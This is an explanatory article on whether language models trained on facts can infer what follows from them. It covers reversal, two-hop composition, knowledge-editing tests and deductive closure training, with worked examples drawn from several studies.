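# Training language models to internalize the logical consequences of facts they know

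## What would it mean for a language model to know what follows from a fact?

A language model is a computer program that, given the start of a passage, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. By choosing one word after another, it can write whole answers. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, from which it learns facts along with grammar and style. Learning a fact this way guarantees little beyond the ability to repeat it. A model that has trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may still be unable to say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed this failure with invented facts of the same form. The same model answers easily when it is given the sentence along with the question.

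The missing answer is a consequence of the fact, meaning a statement that follows from one or more facts, alone or together with background knowledge. Researchers have proposed several ways to train a model so that it learns a fact's consequences along with the fact. To judge whether these methods work, we have to be fairly precise about what we can conclude from a correct answer.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

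A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that change during training and stay fixed while the model answers. Training goes through a text word by word (strictly, by tokens, which are words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to the word that comes next, and the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gives "Showing" a probability of 0.01 after the words "Hay was born in", the penalty is about 4.6; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty. Developers first train the model this way on a huge general collection of texts, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of texts, and it is the obvious way to add a new fact.

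The other way is to write the fact into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Researchers call this having the fact in context. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model no longer has the fact once the prompt is removed. The length of the prompt can also limit performance. When Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put whole document collections into a prompt in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, they cut the largest ones to an eighth of their size, partly because interference in long prompts hurt the model's performance.

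The training penalty has a term for each word of the text but none for a sentence that the text merely implies. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) points out more generally that standard training objectives raise the probability of the statements in the training data, but not necessarily that of their logical consequences. If a consequence also becomes more probable, that is a side effect of how the network generalizes.

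### Deductive closure

Akyürek and colleagues define the ideal by two conditions on the probabilities that a model assigns to statements. The model is coherent if any two statements to which it gives high probability are logically compatible. It is complete if, whenever it gives high probability to P and P implies Q, it also gives high probability to Q. A model that meets both conditions is closed under deduction. The deductive closure of a set of statements is the set together with everything that follows from it.

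If Russ's spouse is Hay and Hay was born in Showing, then Russ's spouse was born in Showing. A model that assigns high probability to the first two statements but low probability to the third is incomplete. It is incoherent if it assigns high probability both to Hay being born in Showing and to Hay being born in another city. Most training methods in this field aim for completeness.

The definition has to be read loosely. Models assign probabilities to strings of words, and a long true sentence can easily be less probable than a short false one, so Akyürek and colleagues compare the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false" as verdicts on a statement. Uncertainty also builds up across premises. If two facts each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true is at least 0.8, but with ten such facts the lower bound falls to zero. Any statement also has infinitely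 many consequences, nearly all of them pointless, so no real system could be strictly complete. The sensible target is approximate closure over the consequences that someone might ask about. A model that met this target could still be wrong, because a consistent set of false statements can also be closed.

Berglund and colleagues note that training teaches a model to predict what people would write, which may differ from what is true, so a model might in some sense have drawn a conclusion and still not produce it. Experimenters can only score outputs, so "knowing" a consequence here means answering questions about it correctly.

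### Four kinds of consequence

The simplest consequence of a fact is a paraphrase of it. For example, "Russ's spouse is Hay" implies that Russ is married to Hay. Lampinen and colleagues use rephrased facts only to check that their model has learned the material, which seems like the right use for them.

A reversal states the same fact with the two names in the opposite order. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. A person would hardly call this an inference, but the two directions are different tasks for a next-word predictor, because the training sentence gives it practice only in producing the title after the composer's name.

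Two-hop composition joins two facts. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires knowing that Russ is married to Hay and where Hay was born. Hay, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity that links the two facts.

Other consequences need background knowledge that the new text does not supply. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, invent a man called Adam Jacobson who was born in the United States, and ask for the currency of his birth country. This is structured like a two-hop question, but only his birthplace is new. The model has to know from pretraining that the United States uses the dollar. Sometimes the background is a skill. Akyürek and colleagues use the question of how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, which a model can answer from his birth and death dates only if it can subtract. A wrong answer to this kind of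 question does not show whether the model failed to use the new fact or lacked the background. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model that has never learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are cannot name a sibling of the British prime minister, however well it has absorbed the news that Starmer holds the office.

### Measuring the failure to combine

Researchers use the compositionality gap to distinguish missing facts from missing inferences. Of the two-hop questions for which a model answers both single-fact questions correctly, the gap is the share it gets wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) and other recent papers trace this measure to Ofir Press and colleagues. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes it in terms of functions. If f maps Russ to his spouse and g maps a person to their birthplace, the answer to the two-hop question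 "Where was Russ's spouse born?" is g(f(Russ)).

Suppose a test has 250 two-hop questions, and a model knows both underlying facts for 100 of them. It answers 60 of those 100 correctly, so the gap is 40/100, or 40%. The other 150 questions are excluded from the gap. If the model gets ten of them right by luck, its plain accuracy is 70/250, or 28%. Plain accuracy doesn't separate ignorance of the facts from failure to combine them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) reports the complement of the gap, here 60%, as latent composability, and counts only answers that the model gives without writing the bridge entity first.

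The measure can err in both directions. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Composition Collapse* that one correct answer to a single-fact question does not show that a model reliably knows the fact, so some apparent failures of composition are failures of recall. They include a question only if the model also answers consistently across several phrasings of each fact. In their tests on chains of dates and events, this stricter rule excluded between 15% and 44% of the cases that the usual rule would have included. The opposite error is to credit a model with composition when it reached the right answer without it.

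### Three ways to ask about Russ

In most experiments on this subject, researchers ask a model the same question under different conditions. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), the source of Russ and Hay, uses all three of the conditions below.

| Condition | Where the facts are | What a correct reply looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from the weights | Learned in fine-tuning, absent from the prompt | Showing |
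| Chain of thought from the weights | Learned in fine-tuning, absent from the prompt | Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing |
| Facts in the prompt | Written in the prompt, never trained on | Showing |

A direct answer is one that the model gives without writing any reasoning first. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before answering. Balesni and colleagues test direct answers by instructing the model to write only the answer. In the condition with the facts in the prompt, they show a model without the fine-tuning the two facts about Russ and Hay, shuffled among the facts about ten other couples, so it still has to find the right ones.

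The direct answer and the chain of thought use the same weights and the same question, and differ only in whether the model may write out intermediate steps. Once the model has written "Hay", it only has to answer a single-fact question. So if a model succeeds with a chain of thought and fails without one, both facts are in its weights and it can retrieve them, but it has trouble getting from one to the other without writing. Balesni and colleagues suspect this is because training on the marriage teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an output, whereas the second step, done without writing, needs "Hay" as an input.

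To find out why a model fails to answer a question directly, we can ask it the same question with the facts in the prompt, still without letting it reason in writing. If it then succeeds, it understands the question and can draw the inference, so the earlier failure comes from how it learns facts into its weights or retrieves them. This conclusion holds only if the model can't reason in writing in either case. If it may do so when the facts are in the prompt, its success could come from the written reasoning rather than from having the facts there.

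These conditions need two controls. Single-fact questions test whether the model learned the facts from fine-tuning, and testing a model that has never seen the facts measures how often guessing succeeds. The guessing control only works if the facts are new, so Lampinen and colleagues rewrote a real hierarchy of animals and objects in made-up words, with "gruds" for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. Balesni and colleagues let the model write its answer, whereas Lampinen and colleagues compare the probabilities it assigns to a right answer and several wrong ones. This is also a direct-answer test, but an easier one, because the right answer only has to be more probable than a few wrong ones.

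### What a test item looks like

Two of the standard tests come from knowledge editing, which tries to change a chosen fact in a model's weights without changing others. Researchers used to check only that the edited model could state the new fact in several phrasings and that unrelated facts were unchanged. Both tests also check propagation, which means that training a model on a new fact also changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact.

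*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from chains of two to four true facts. One chain runs from the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, to his employer, Pixar, to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. The test item then makes two false edits, changing the creator of *WALL-E* to James Watt and moving the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The question is in which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, and the answer should change from Emeryville to Beijing. The model has to combine both edits with the unedited fact that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. Each item has three phrasings of the question, and the model needs to answer only one correctly, which is rather generous. *MQuAKE* also excludes every chain containing a fact that GPT-J, an older open model with six billion weights, could not recall, so anyone testing a different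 model has to repeat that check.

RippleEdits, the test that Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built from about 5,000 edits, surrounds each edit with questions of six kinds. In their running example the musician Prince acquires an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of question concern what ought to change:

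- logical generalization: who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling?
- composition with a fact about the new sibling: what is the profession of Prince's sibling?
- composition with a fact that leads to Prince: who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?
- aliases: who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson?

The remaining two concern what should not change. Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling, and Prince should still have the same mother.

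The Paisley Park question has a weakness: its new answer, Nicholas Carminowe, is in the edited sentence itself, so a model that has merely become too likely to produce that name will pass. In the portion of RippleEdits that Liu and colleagues used for testing, the answers to 31.9% of the questions appeared word for word in the edit. They score those questions separately, which is a sensible precaution for anyone using the test.

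### Stored consequences and latent composition

A model can correctly answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" in two ways. It may recall a conclusion it met in training, in those words or others, which is a stored consequence. Or it may have learned the marriage and the birthplace separately and combined them inside the network while giving a direct answer, which is latent composition. The difference matters because nobody can write out in advance every conclusion that someone may want, though it makes no difference to a user with only that one question. A thousand facts form nearly half a million pairs, although most pairs yield nothing of interest.

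A right answer looks the same whether the model recalled it or composed it from other facts, so the evidence has to come from the training text. A right answer can show composition only if the conclusion appears nowhere in that text, in any wording, which is hard to establish for facts about the real world. Yang and colleagues discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might find the year, 1984, and then the host. But its training text surely includes many pages that mention both Johansson and the United States, and it may produce the country from that association alone, or because "United States" is a good guess whenever a sentence calls for a country.

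To prevent this, they kept only questions whose first and last entities never appear in the same document. Because most developers do not publish their training data, the researchers searched a stand-in collection of about 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded questions that a model might guess without considering the person or thing asked about. By their count, 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset were open to shortcuts of this kind. Balesni and colleagues avoid the search by inventing the facts, so that no earlier text about Russ can have supplied the answer. They also put the two facts in separate training documents. This separation matters even when no document states the conclusion, because a model that sees the marriage and the birthplace in one document can learn that "Showing" tends to follow "Russ" without connecting the two through Hay.

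One can also look for the bridge entity inside the network. Khandelwal and Pavlick translate a model's intermediate states into words. When a small Llama model turned a word into the Spanish for its opposite, the English opposite usually appeared in those states. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director usually did not appear, even when the answer was correct. The director's absence suggests, but does not prove, that the answer was in the training text, and the decoding method may have missed the director.

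Withholding the consequences from training is the better test, though a failure on it is weaker evidence than a success. Balesni and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on invented facts differs greatly from how models acquire most of their knowledge, so a model may fail the test and still combine facts it learned in other ways. Methods such as deductive closure training, in which a model writes out consequences and then trains on them, need a stricter test. The experimenter has to hold back the test questions and also search the generated text for the tested conclusions, because a conclusion the model wrote for itself during training is as much a stored consequence as one a person wrote.

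## Does training on separate facts teach a model to combine them?

Reversal is the simplest inference to test in this way, because it needs only one fact. Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. In one group of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in another, the description always came first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such facts hold in either direction. The researchers wrote each fact in 30 paraphrases and fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on them.

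When the description came first in training, the largest model (175 billion weights) named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time, but gave the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in the other. Given the description, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set, so the score of zero wasn't hiding partial learning. Other training settings didn't help, and neither did a dataset more than ten times as large.

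The training penalty makes this failure less surprising. For a sentence that puts A before B, the penalty is roughly −log P(A) − log P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the probability of B once A has appeared. It doesn't include P(A | B), which the reversed question depends on. Probability theory doesn't link the two statements either, because "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, and a model can consistently give one a high probability and the other a low one. So training on the first doesn't directly reward predicting the second. But people often state a fact in both orders, so a good learner might still have picked up the connection, and Berglund and colleagues regard the failure to do so as the surprising part.

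Changing the training objective helps, as we would expect if the objective is to blame. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns to fill gaps in a text as well as to continue it. On one version of the reversal test, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept the usual objective but trained on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with the names left intact. This works well on reversal tasks, but the model is then trained on the backward direction rather than inferring it. They also point out that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order even in trillions of words.

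Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern in real facts. With ten attempts at each question, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama models without that kind of training also did worse at naming the child than the parent.

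### Two invented facts

A model that can't reverse a fact might still be able to chain two facts in their usual order. To test this, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 sets of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For 450 sets, the training data included the marriage, the birthplace, and the two-hop question answered both directly and with a chain of thought. For the other 243, it included only the marriage and the birthplace, and they kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each item was phrased in 30 ways, giving 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 question-answer pairs for training.

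The 450 complete sets make the experiment much stronger because they gave the models 13,500 examples of the kind of direct answer needed on the test. An unfamiliar task therefore can't explain a failure. The researchers also made the test easier by putting 20 worked examples in the prompt and by limiting the open models' choices to cities that were answers to some test question.

They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and could answer the held-out two-hop questions with a chain of thought, although GPT-4o did so less reliably than GPT-4o-mini. When the models answered directly, their accuracy stayed at chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also check the probabilities of different answers. As with the reversed names, the right city was about as improbable throughout training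 as a city taken from a question about someone else.

Varying the training mixture for Llama changed little. Removing either the chain-of-thought examples or all the two-hop examples made its written reasoning worse and left its direct answers at chance.

### The order of the layers

One explanation is the models' architecture. All the models here are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B), each working on the output of the layers below it. Earlier research suggests that a model stores a fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. To answer directly where Russ's spouse was born, the model has to look up the marriage and then the birthplace in a single pass through the stack. If the marriage is stored in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the model has already passed the layer with Hay's birthplace by the time it identifies Hay as the spouse.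 A chain of thought avoids the problem because once the model has written "Hay", the name goes back in at the first layer.

Balesni and colleagues show with a calculation that this explanation is incomplete. If facts are stored at random depths, the marriage will lie below the birthplace about half the time, so the model should get about 50% of the questions right. This is a minimum, since a model may store a fact in several places. With two copies of each fact at random depths, the order fails only if both copies of the birthplace lie below both copies of the marriage. That happens one time in six, so the model should get about 83% right. The models scored far below both figures.

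The calculation assumes that depth is random. If fine-tuning always stored marriages in higher layers than birthplaces, layer order could explain a total failure. The researchers tested this by forcing the right order. They trained Llama on the marriages while only its lower layers (0 to 12) could change, then on the birthplaces while only layers 12 to 24 could change, and then on the two-hop questions with every layer free. They went through these stages twice to limit forgetting. The right answers became slightly more probable but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also damaged the model's recall of single facts and its written reasoning, so this was not a perfectly clean test, but layer order is unlikely to have been the only obstacle.

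In their other intervention, Balesni and colleagues tried to make the network find Hay. Ordinary training penalizes only wrong final answers, and a network can get "Showing" right for a training question by memorizing it. They therefore added a second penalty on the network's internal state in layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. In one version, the penalty was low if that state could be decoded into the word "Hay". In another, it was low if the state resembled the vector the network uses when "Hay" appears in its input. The network learned to satisfy the penalty on its training questions, but this didn't carry over to other couples, and the direct answers didn't improve. Both versions reward the network only for finding Hay, not for using Hay to look anything up. A penalty that covered the second step might do better, but Balesni and colleagues considered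 it too hard to implement at this scale.

### When combination succeeds

Llama scored above chance when both facts about a couple were in the same training document. Putting unrelated remarks between the two facts, about the couple's heights and their love of climbing, barely lowered accuracy. Adding facts about three other couples lowered it more, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance. Because Llama could have learned a shortcut from "Russ" to "Showing", it is hard to count these successes as composition.

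Llama also beat chance, without fine-tuning, when both facts were in the prompt. Even this seemingly basic ability takes a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to eight billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. They received three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. None reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing.

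The most informative success came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favourite programming language. To answer, the model had to recall from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, on subjects such as countries and programming languages, and 63 types of question. Llama recalled the invented facts over 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. When answering directly, it got the two-hop questions right about 20% of the time.

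Nadia is fictional, so no earlier text can have linked her to Odersky, and the fine-tuning text never mentioned him. This is good evidence that a model can combine separately learned facts without writing out intermediate steps. But 20% is low. Even if the model knew the old fact behind every question it got right, it combined the facts in under a third of the cases where it knew both, a compositionality gap of very roughly 70%. Results also varied considerably between types of question.

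Balesni and colleagues can't explain why one old fact makes such a difference. They ruled out the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases. If fine-tuning simply stored facts in an unusable form, the fact about Nadia should have been unusable too.

### What pretraining contributes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the idea of combining new facts with old ones in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. The new fact can be either the first or the second step of the inference. A model that learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo should be able to say what language people speak in his city. A model that learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo should be able to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

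The researchers scored a model by the rank it gave the right answer among the possible ones, with 0 being the most probable. This is more lenient than asking the model to write the answer. Before fine-tuning, OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion weights, gave the right answer an average rank of a little over 9, the same as guessing among about twenty options. They then fine-tuned the model on the facts while keeping some of its layers fixed.

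| Layers kept fixed | Rank when the new fact is needed first (John Doe's language) | Rank when the new fact is needed second (the temple's mayor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no training) | 9.3 | 9.5 |

The model learned the new facts perfectly in each of the top three rows, so a recall test would not have distinguished them. But a fact stored only in the late layers was almost useless as a starting point, and one stored only in the early layers was almost useless as a continuation. Layer order therefore matters, but ordinary fine-tuning mostly avoids this problem by storing facts at many depths, which may be why forcing the order did so little for Russ and Hay.

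Two other papers offer similar evidence. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* moves selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one, and finds that a model can retrieve a new fact either while it reads the entity's name or at the last word before the answer. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* measures how many two-hop questions models of different sizes can learn. Its results suggest that a model must learn each fact twice to answer directly, but not to answer with a chain of thought.

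Even when a model stores facts in the right places, it needs a mechanism to retrieve them and pass the result along. Feng and colleagues call this mechanism extractive structures and propose that it forms during pretraining. Suppose a model has already learned that a man lives in Tokyo when it is trained on the statement that people in his city speak Japanese. It can memorize the new statement, or it can learn to retrieve "Tokyo" and infer the language. If it is trained on the statement before it has learned where the man lives, it can only memorize the statement.

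Feng and colleagues used made-up relations to test the prediction that the order of the training text should matter. They assigned each city a random animal, so that if Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They then trained models on both kinds of statement about one group of people, followed by only the "dax" statements about new people. The models could infer the right animals for the new people if the first group's "wug" statements had come after the "dax" statements or been mixed in with them. When all the "wug" statements had come first, the models did much worse, although they had learned every training statement equally well. The effect appeared in OLMo and in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

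To isolate the mechanism, they then took the change in OLMo's weights from training on "wug" statements and added it to a copy that had learned different "dax" facts. The right animals for those different facts moved from an average rank of 9.1 to 1.1. As a control, they added the weight change from a model that had trained on the "wug" statements without first learning the "dax" facts, and the rank only reached 8.4. So training on written-out consequences can teach a model to draw more of them. The added weight change also carried over some of the original animals, with a rank of 3.3, which means that the model had memorized conclusions as well. A test on the original people alone could not have distinguished this memorization from learning to draw consequences.

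However, the new people lived in the same cities as the old ones, so the models had already been trained to get from Tokyo to the tiger.

### Facts that have never been part of a combination

Practice at combining facts may be essential. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For only some of these people, the training text also included two-hop statements, such as when the person's friend was born. They then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about some of the people in that group.

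For people who had appeared only in biographies, the models answered single-fact questions correctly up to 97% of the time and two-hop questions 1% to 2% of the time. Trying nine formats for the extra text didn't change this, nor did switching from a GPT-2 design to a Llama-style one. For people who had appeared in two-hop statements but not in the fine-tuning questions, direct answers to two-hop questions were correct up to 76% of the time. The models may have been recalling the two-hop statements they had seen about these people rather than combining facts. Karmim and colleagues think that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone, which is consistent with this interpretation.

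For the people covered by the extra text, accuracy depended heavily on the text's format. Accuracy on direct answers stayed at about 2% when every two-hop statement named the friend. When the statements left the friend out, as the test questions do, it reached 54% with ordinary sentences and 71% with a terse database format. Spelling out each step in the training text may therefore not help a model that has to answer immediately, even if it helps a reader.

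Other small models show the same failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* finds that they fail when the second fact never appeared in a two-hop training example, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, find almost no success when the bridge entity never appeared in one. The 243 held-out couples fit this pattern exactly, since the training data used Hay's birthplace only as a separate fact. The mayor of Tokyo fits less well, because OLMo ranked the right name near the top even though that new fact had also never been part of a combination. The lenient scoring may partly explain this, as may the many other connections in which Tokyo appeared in OLMo's training data.

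A mathematical result suggests why a familiar bridge entity would help. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified network can answer two-hop questions only if its training also includes examples that map each bridge entity to itself. Without them, the network's representation of Hay as an answer has almost nothing in common with its representation of Hay as the subject of a question. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) finds signs that large models already learn this link during pretraining for the entities they know. That would explain why Scala works as a bridge and Hay doesn't. But the training answers in the spouse experiment repeated the name, as in "Hay was born in Showing" after a question about Hay, so copying a name is evidently not enough to create the link.

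Old facts also differ in how useful they are. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studies inferences that usually hold but don't follow strictly. It distinguishes active facts, which support such inferences, from inert facts, which a model can recall but not use in this way. A model can therefore pass the usual single-fact check on an inert fact. Whether the facts were linearly readable before fine-tuning was a better guide to how well a model would generalize than whether it could recall them. A fact is linearly readable if a weighted sum of the network's internal values is enough to recover it.

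These results all come from fairly small models. Larger models do much better on real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions without chain of thought, although its training text may well have already combined some of the facts involved.

### Judging a method that adds one new fact

Many tests of new training methods pair one new fact with old knowledge. Examples include the question about the currency of Adam Jacobson's birth country and many of the questions in RippleEdits. Plain fine-tuning already gets some of these right, so a new method deserves credit only for its improvement over plain fine-tuning.

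For that comparison to be fair, researchers need to choose the fine-tuned model's learning rate carefully. Feng and colleagues often found that models drew the inferences only at certain learning rates. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on facts like Nadia's with a learning rate less than a tenth of the one they used for the spouses. At a poorly chosen rate, the comparison model could recall every new fact but infer nothing, and almost any method would look good beside it. Methods that change only a few layers may work on questions that start from the new fact but fail on questions that end with it, so testing only one kind would give a misleading score.

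Even a fair win in this setting is little evidence that a model can combine two new facts. A model that learns of a change of prime minister can rely on what it already knows about the country and often about the politician. But a model trained on a company's internal documents has to connect people, projects and decisions that are all new to it, as in the case of Russ and Hay.

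## Can a model write out the consequences of a fact and learn from them?

A model trained on the news that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister may still name Carrie Johnson, Boris Johnson's wife, when asked who is married to the prime minister. An obvious remedy is to add the right answer to the training text. In deductive closure training, which Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes the added text itself. It can draw inferences fairly well from a fact in its prompt, so it is given one there, lists statements that follow from it, and then trains on them.

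Some of those statements will be wrong, so the method includes a step that selects the set of statements most likely to be true together. Earlier systems used similar steps to make a model's answers consistent, but without changing its weights.

### Consistency without training

One of the first systems, *BeliefBank* (2021), gave a model an external memory for its answers and used a constraint solver to remove contradictions among them. People had to write the solver's rules by hand. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022) introduced ConCoRD, which got its rules from a second model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

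REFLEX, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) presented in *Language Models with Rationality*, has the model supply the background statements too. In their example, a model answers "true" to the claims that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, with more confidence about spiders. REFLEX prompts it for reasons why each claim might be true, then for reasons behind those reasons, building a graph that averages more than 350 statements per question. The model labels each statement true or false, with a degree of confidence. A solver then looks for the way to remove the conflicts with the smallest total penalty, where overriding a confident label carries a larger penalty than overriding a doubtful one. In this example, it changes the label on the spider claim to false.

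On three sets of questions, REFLEX made the statements 8 to 11 percentage points more consistent without lowering the accuracy of the answers. But REFLEX doesn't change the model, so the procedure has to run again for every new question. Deductive closure training runs a similar procedure once, before fine-tuning, so that the model can later answer without it.

### From one statement to a training set

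The method starts from a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source, a user who wants to add a new fact, or the model itself. One prompt has the model write implications of the seed, following an example that lists three implications of a claim about Cleopatra. A second prompt has it write statements that look similar to the seed but contradict it.

In an optional next step, the model double-checks each generated statement by writing a short discussion of whether the seed implies or contradicts it, and then a verdict. The program discards the statement unless the model gives a high probability to "yes". Written reasoning can therefore help prepare the training text even if the trained model later has to answer directly.

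Next, the program estimates how likely each statement is to be true. It shows the model five labelled examples, such as "Dracula was written by Bram Stoker", labelled true, and then the statement without a label. It takes the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" as the next word and scales them to add up to one. The model sees each statement separately, without the seed that produced it.

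Let t₀ be the label of the seed s, and let t₁ to tₙ be the labels of the generated statements r₁ to rₙ, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The probability of a complete set of labels T is the product of the separate probabilities:

p(T) = p(t₀ | s) × p(t₁ | r₁) × … × p(tₙ | rₙ)

A second function, c(T), is 1 if the labels are consistent and 0 if they are not. They are consistent if the seed is false, or if the seed and all its implications are true and all its contradictions are false. The program chooses the labels that maximize

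c(T) × p(T)

and then fine-tunes the model to maximize the sum of tⱼ log p(rⱼ) over the seed and the generated statements. Because tⱼ is zero for a false statement, only the true ones remain in the sum. For tasks in which the model has to check claims, the false ones are useful too: the model trains on a request to verify the statement, followed by the answer "False".

Suppose the model gives the seed a 0.6 probability of being true, its one implication 0.2, and its one contradiction 0.9. There are eight ways to label the three statements true or false.

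| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Probability | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.108 | No |
| True | True | False | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012 | Yes |
| True | False | True | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432 | No |
| True | False | False | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.048 | No |
| False | True | True | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.072 | Yes |
| False | True | False | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008 | Yes |
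| False | False | True | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288 | Yes |
| False | False | False | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.032 | Yes |

If each statement took its more probable label, the seed and its contradiction would both be true, which is impossible. The only consistent labeling that keeps the seed true scores 0.012. Labeling the seed and its implication false and the contradiction true scores 0.288, so the program relabels the seed as false, although the model alone would have labeled it true.

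When the model is confident in the seed, the opposite happens. With probabilities of 0.95 for the seed, 0.4 for the implication and 0.3 for the contradiction, labeling the seed and implication true and the contradiction false scores 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.266. The best alternative that labels the seed false scores only 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.021. The model therefore trains on the implication as true, which is how the method can teach a model a consequence it had rated as more likely false than true.

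Under this formula, a seed that starts with a probability below 0.5 can never be labeled true, however plausible its implications are. A false seed places no restriction on the other statements, so each of them can take whichever label the model finds more probable. A plausible implication therefore adds the same factor whether the seed is true or false, while an implausible one counts against the seed. Giving a seed no credit for plausible implications seems defensible, since false claims often have them, but it means that generating more statements only adds chances to reject the seed.

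When the seed comes from a trusted source or is a new fact that someone wants to add, the program skips this weighing and fixes the seed as true. Only one set of labels is then consistent, with every implication true and every contradiction false. In the table above, the implication would be labeled true despite its probability of 0.2. New facts have to be fixed as true because a model will often assign them a low probability, and the weighing would then label them false. But the model's probabilities then no longer filter out bad implications, so only the double-check can catch them.

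### Why a model might learn from its own text

If a model writes its own seeds, its own implications and its own verdicts, it isn't obvious why training on the result should make it more accurate. Akyürek and colleagues prove that it can under two conditions. Take a question q that the model writes as an implication of some seed question and answer:

- Whichever seed question led to q, the answer to the seed question was correct with probability at least p*.
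- With a correct seed question and answer in its prompt, the model is on average at least 1/p* times as likely to answer q correctly as it is without them.

They conclude that training then makes a correct answer to q more probable. After enough training, the model without a prompt answers q as it did, on average, when its prompt contained one of the seeds. At least a share p* of those seeds had correct answers, and with them the right answer to q was at least 1/p* times as probable as it was without a prompt before training. The two factors cancel, so the conditions guarantee only that accuracy doesn't fall, even if every wrong seed led to a wrong answer. Accuracy rises if either factor exceeds its minimum, or if wrong seeds sometimes lead to right answers.

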